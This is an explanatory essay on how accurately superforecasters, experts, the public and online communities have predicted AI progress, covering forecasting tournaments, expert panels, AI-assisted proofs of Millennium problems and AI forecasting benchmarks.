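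The score rewards forecasters for stating what they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% and says so should expect a score of 0.21 (0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09). If they said 0% to sound decisive, they should expect a worse score of 0.30. The score also rewards calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. But calibration isn't enough for a good score. Someone who forecasts the average chance of rain every day may be well calibrated without helping anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

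Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports that the combined forecasts of superforecasters scored 0.146, compared with 0.195 for those of regular forecasters. However, the tournament questions were deliberately written to avoid the ambiguity found in many real decisions.

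### Thirty-eight questions from 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants made their own forecasts, debated them within their own group, then debated again in mixed groups and revised their forecasts. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

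By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to AI's later achievements.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its actual score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
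| Its actual score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its actual score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these forecasts are treated as four yes-or-no questions, the experts' average Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, which is a harsh benchmark for people who had to spread their probability over many possible scores or years and so couldn't put 50% on each. Both groups clearly expected less progress from AI than occurred, and superforecasters were further off. The four results are not independent, because anyone who underestimated how fast AI would improve in general was likely to get all four wrong.

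Experts and superforecasters tied across all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be luck. Experts were closer on AI but further off on climate technology. For example, their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram. Superforecasters said $4.50, and the real price was $7.50. A general habit of expecting technology to advance quickly would produce this pattern, so the experts' better record on AI may not come entirely from understanding AI.

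Both groups beat a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. This doesn't show that better news sources made the difference, because superforecasters had qualified by being accurate and everyone in the tournament had months to think and argue.

However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat extending the trend either.

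AI had already surprised forecasters before the tournament. In mid-2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional superforecasters predicted progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. Their forecasts were too low, and so were forecasters' predictions in a follow-up contest, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). In the follow-up, experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did, the reverse of the tournament result.

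### Slower forecasts from a gloomier public

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks for new forecasts every month. The panel includes 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Most of the public group had taken an active part in earlier research, so they may think about such questions more carefully than most people.

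In the institute's comparisons of median forecasts, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of cases and more in 21%. For instance, experts predicted that generative AI would assist 18% of US working hours in 2030, while the public predicted 10%. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists made much the same forecasts, so employees of AI companies don't seem unusually optimistic about their own technology, at least on this panel.

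The institute's June 2026 update, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, covers a survey from that April and May.

| Question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| When AI will complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| AI's expected importance by 2040, on a ten-level scale | 7.25 | 8.06 | 7.89 |
| Share who expect AI to benefit the US over the next 20 years | 42% | 57.5% | 69.8% |

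The public expected less of AI and was also more pessimistic about its effects. Some people who fear AI surely expect rapid progress, but the public as a whole seems to underestimate AI's abilities while worrying about what it will do to the country. This suggests that alarming coverage does not work simply by making AI seem more powerful than it is.

On the ten-level scale, level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months, the average answer rose more in groups with more forecasting practice. It rose by 0.39 levels among superforecasters who answered both surveys, 0.20 among experts and 0.07 among the public.

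Even the newer forecasts soon looked cautious. Panelists predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. All three groups gave medians between 3 and 3.5 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

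Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. Experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. AI company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd thinks a reader would have done well by assuming that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. This complicates the complaint that journalists who repeat companies' predictions are spreading hype. Some leaders were further off, however. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI would probably exceed any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025, and it did not.

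### Two Millennium problems in eleven weeks

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million reward. As of 2025, only one had been solved. The median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve another by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI says it cracked one of math's grand challenges*). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines of computer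 code, which independent mathematicians checked with several programs.

The solution of Navier–Stokes alone settled the panel's question. Experts who had forecast 30%, 60% and 81% receive Brier scores of 0.49, 0.16 and 0.04 respectively, where lower is better. But the outcome favours the 81% forecast over the 30% forecast by a ratio of only 2.7 to 1, which is weak evidence about who forecasts better. The solution of Riemann adds less evidence than a second independent test would, because similar technology solved both problems in the same autumn.

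The timing is more informative than the score. An expert who spread the 60% evenly over the years to 2040 would have given only about a 5% chance of success by September 2026. Later forecasts were also too low. After Navier–Stokes was solved, superforecasters on the panel gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem before the end of the year.

A single result can refute a claim that something is impossible, so anyone who had said that AI could never solve a problem of this kind was wrong. But one result can't show whether a person's 60% forecasts come true 60% of the time, and it reveals little about AI's other abilities. Williams suggests that AI might be able to solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

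### What niche communities put on record

LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum are mainly places for argument, and much of what people write there contains no forecast that could be scored. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus give probabilities and dates, and many of them also belong to those two communities. The best-known predictions from people in these circles have had mixed results.

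| Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|
| *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay | Mostly right on technology, mostly wrong on politics and culture |
| *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others | Measurable progress at 65–75% of the predicted speed |
| Todd's March 2025 article on AI by 2030 | Progress faster than predicted |
| Metaculus on the Riemann hypothesis | Expected about 2035, proved in 2026 |

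Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is probably the strongest evidence in the communities' favour. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026), a LessWrong post, credits him with predicting that programs for completing text would become chatbots, then systems that write notes to themselves, then agents. He also expected the largest training run of 2024 to use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. Nardo attributes such successes to taking steady upward trends seriously even when they led to conclusions that sounded like science fiction. (Individual participants in the 2022 tournament could not beat the rule of extending the trend either.) Nardo argues that these methods work much less well for politics, which increasingly determines what happens with AI.

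*AI 2027* erred in the other direction, predicting progress that was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario and estimated that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, newer data suggested about 75%. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75% from the start, so they did not choose the most flattering method. They also judged that most of the scenario's predictions without numbers were on schedule, but such predictions are easier to grade generously.

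Members of these communities are more likely than most people to expect very powerful AI soon, yet Metaculus users predicted progress in mathematics far too late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows that as late as July their forecast for a proof of the hypothesis was in the 2040s. He notes that many users don't update their forecasts, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, though still well after 2026.

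Only 17 forecasters answered a Metaculus question from 2024 about when AI would settle a Millennium problem. Their median answer was December 2035, and they put about a quarter of their combined probability on dates before 2030. A proof counts only if the AI worked independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes it. The Riemann proof may never count, because Alpöge guided the work. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about what AI can do and still avoid a bad score.

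People who praise a community's early warnings can overlook its misses. If 64 people each guessed six yes-or-no events by tossing a coin, we would expect one of them to get all six right, and someone who found that person afterwards might credit them with foresight. A fair judgment of a community would require listing all its dated forecasts before knowing the outcomes, including those from members who are no longer quoted. Nobody appears to have done this for LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum.

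Warnings without dates or probabilities are even harder to judge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, responded to the Riemann proof by calling it "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", a sign of danger that people had named decades in advance. Williams traces part of the proof's symbolic importance to a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computing material to prove the Riemann hypothesis. AI has now helped to prove it without doing this. Bostrom was describing a possibility, so the proof can't be counted as either a failure or a success in predicting catastrophe.

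### Self-selection, deference and shared assumptions

People who think AI risk is silly mostly don't join forums about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about the main ideas in AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. As in the surveys of AI researchers, it is unclear whether studying the danger worries people or worried people study it more. Superforecasters are self-selected too, since people who enter forecasting tournaments tend to enjoy forecasting.

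Deference makes a group look better informed than it is. A newcomer who thinks an event has a 5% chance, but sees respected members say 30%, may sensibly move to 25%. Their public forecast then adds little new information. Experienced forecasters also defer. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that one superforecaster, given the current prediction market price in a 2024 exercise, wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right".

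Combining many forecasts improves accuracy because people's errors partly cancel out, but errors that everyone shares do not. If *n* people make errors of similar size, and *r* is the correlation between any two people's errors, then combining their forecasts is worth as much as combining this many independent ones:

independent forecasters = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the errors in 100 people's forecasts have a correlation of 0.5, the group is equivalent to about two independent forecasters. Even with a correlation of 0.1, it is equivalent to only about nine. Nobody knows the correlation for LessWrong, but its members have read many of the same essays and watch the same measures of AI progress.

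Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, find that the field relies on a narrow set of methods and academic disciplines. They want historians of technology, cognitive scientists and others to challenge its assumptions. They also point out that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, under the researchers' direction.

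Oliver Habryka claims that LessWrong influenced the leaders of the biggest AI developers, which would make the community's forecasting record harder to judge. If people who read a prediction then work to make it come true, its success partly reflects the community's influence.

### An error that forum readers caught

Niche communities can also be good at finding mistakes in other people's work. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in its first report on the expert panel that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that experts had instead been asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events.

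titotal, a blogger on the forum, explained why the difference matters. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. They expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it does not. The correct answer to the panel's question would then be about 36% (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%), even though the expert's own estimate was 23%. So the panel's average of 23% could have come from experts who thought rapid progress less likely than that, or from experts who had misread the question. One superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading it.

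The institute corrected the wording in its report and its forum post. It defended asking about the panel's future answers, saying researchers could score those forecasts later even if people still disagreed in 2030 about whether progress had been rapid. It also argued that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that one question out of 18 did not invalidate the rest.

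But the Forecasting Research Institute could not correct the answers of people who had misunderstood the question. The old wording also survives in copies, including the institute's launch post on LessWrong. A newspaper reader or podcast listener who met the 23% figure in November 2025 would have had little chance of hearing about the correction.

Bouchard raised another objection, which the new wording did not answer. The panel's "slow" scenario for 2030 already includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and starting from such an ambitious baseline may have pushed people towards faster forecasts. Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching even the slow scenario's abilities by the end of 2030 at well under 0.1%. If AI does reach them by then, that forecast will have a Brier score of almost exactly 1.

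### From benchmark scores to extinction

In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants expected neither consistently more nor consistently less danger than the least accurate quarter. Accurate forecasters disagree about the risk of extinction, so readers can't settle that argument by comparing forecasting records.

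That disagreement can be very large. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower. Superforecasters' poor forecasts of AI benchmark results weaken the case for trusting their low figure more because of their records, but don't show that 20% is right.

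Benchmark forecasts test only one part of an estimate of extinction risk. Suppose two people with excellent records on AI progress both give a 90% chance that very powerful AI will exist by 2040. One thinks such AI would have a 20% chance of causing extinction, and the other thinks 0.1%. Their overall estimates are 18% and 0.09%, a 200-fold difference that comes entirely from a question on which neither has any record. Part of that question is how governments and companies would react to dangerous AI, and Nardo finds the niche communities' forecasts weakest on politics.

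The tournament's next large group of questions will have answers in 2030. For one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The answer will give more evidence about how fast AI is advancing, but little about whether people can keep control of such systems.

### A cheap second opinion

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests how accurately AI systems forecast future events. Some questions are about things such as economic figures, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above superforecasters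 on the market questions.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the humans answered only once, in July 2024, and mostly worked alone. Its superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026.

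Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. Dominus checked 527 entrants, most of them AI systems, and found that 442 did worse on market questions than if they had repeated the price they were shown. After correcting for the number of tests, none clearly beat the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

A more recent comparison also found human forecasters and AI systems about level. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that luck could easily explain. A year earlier, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

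The main benefit of AI forecasters for readers is a cheap way to check claims about the near future. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that a team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. Someone who reads that a law will pass or a company will release a model by March can now get a reasonable probability from an AI forecaster in minutes. But researchers don't yet know how well AI forecasters handle less conventional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another.

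AI forecasters can also be very confident and wrong about something new. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance that an effort like Alpöge's would prove the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window. Claude also called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.
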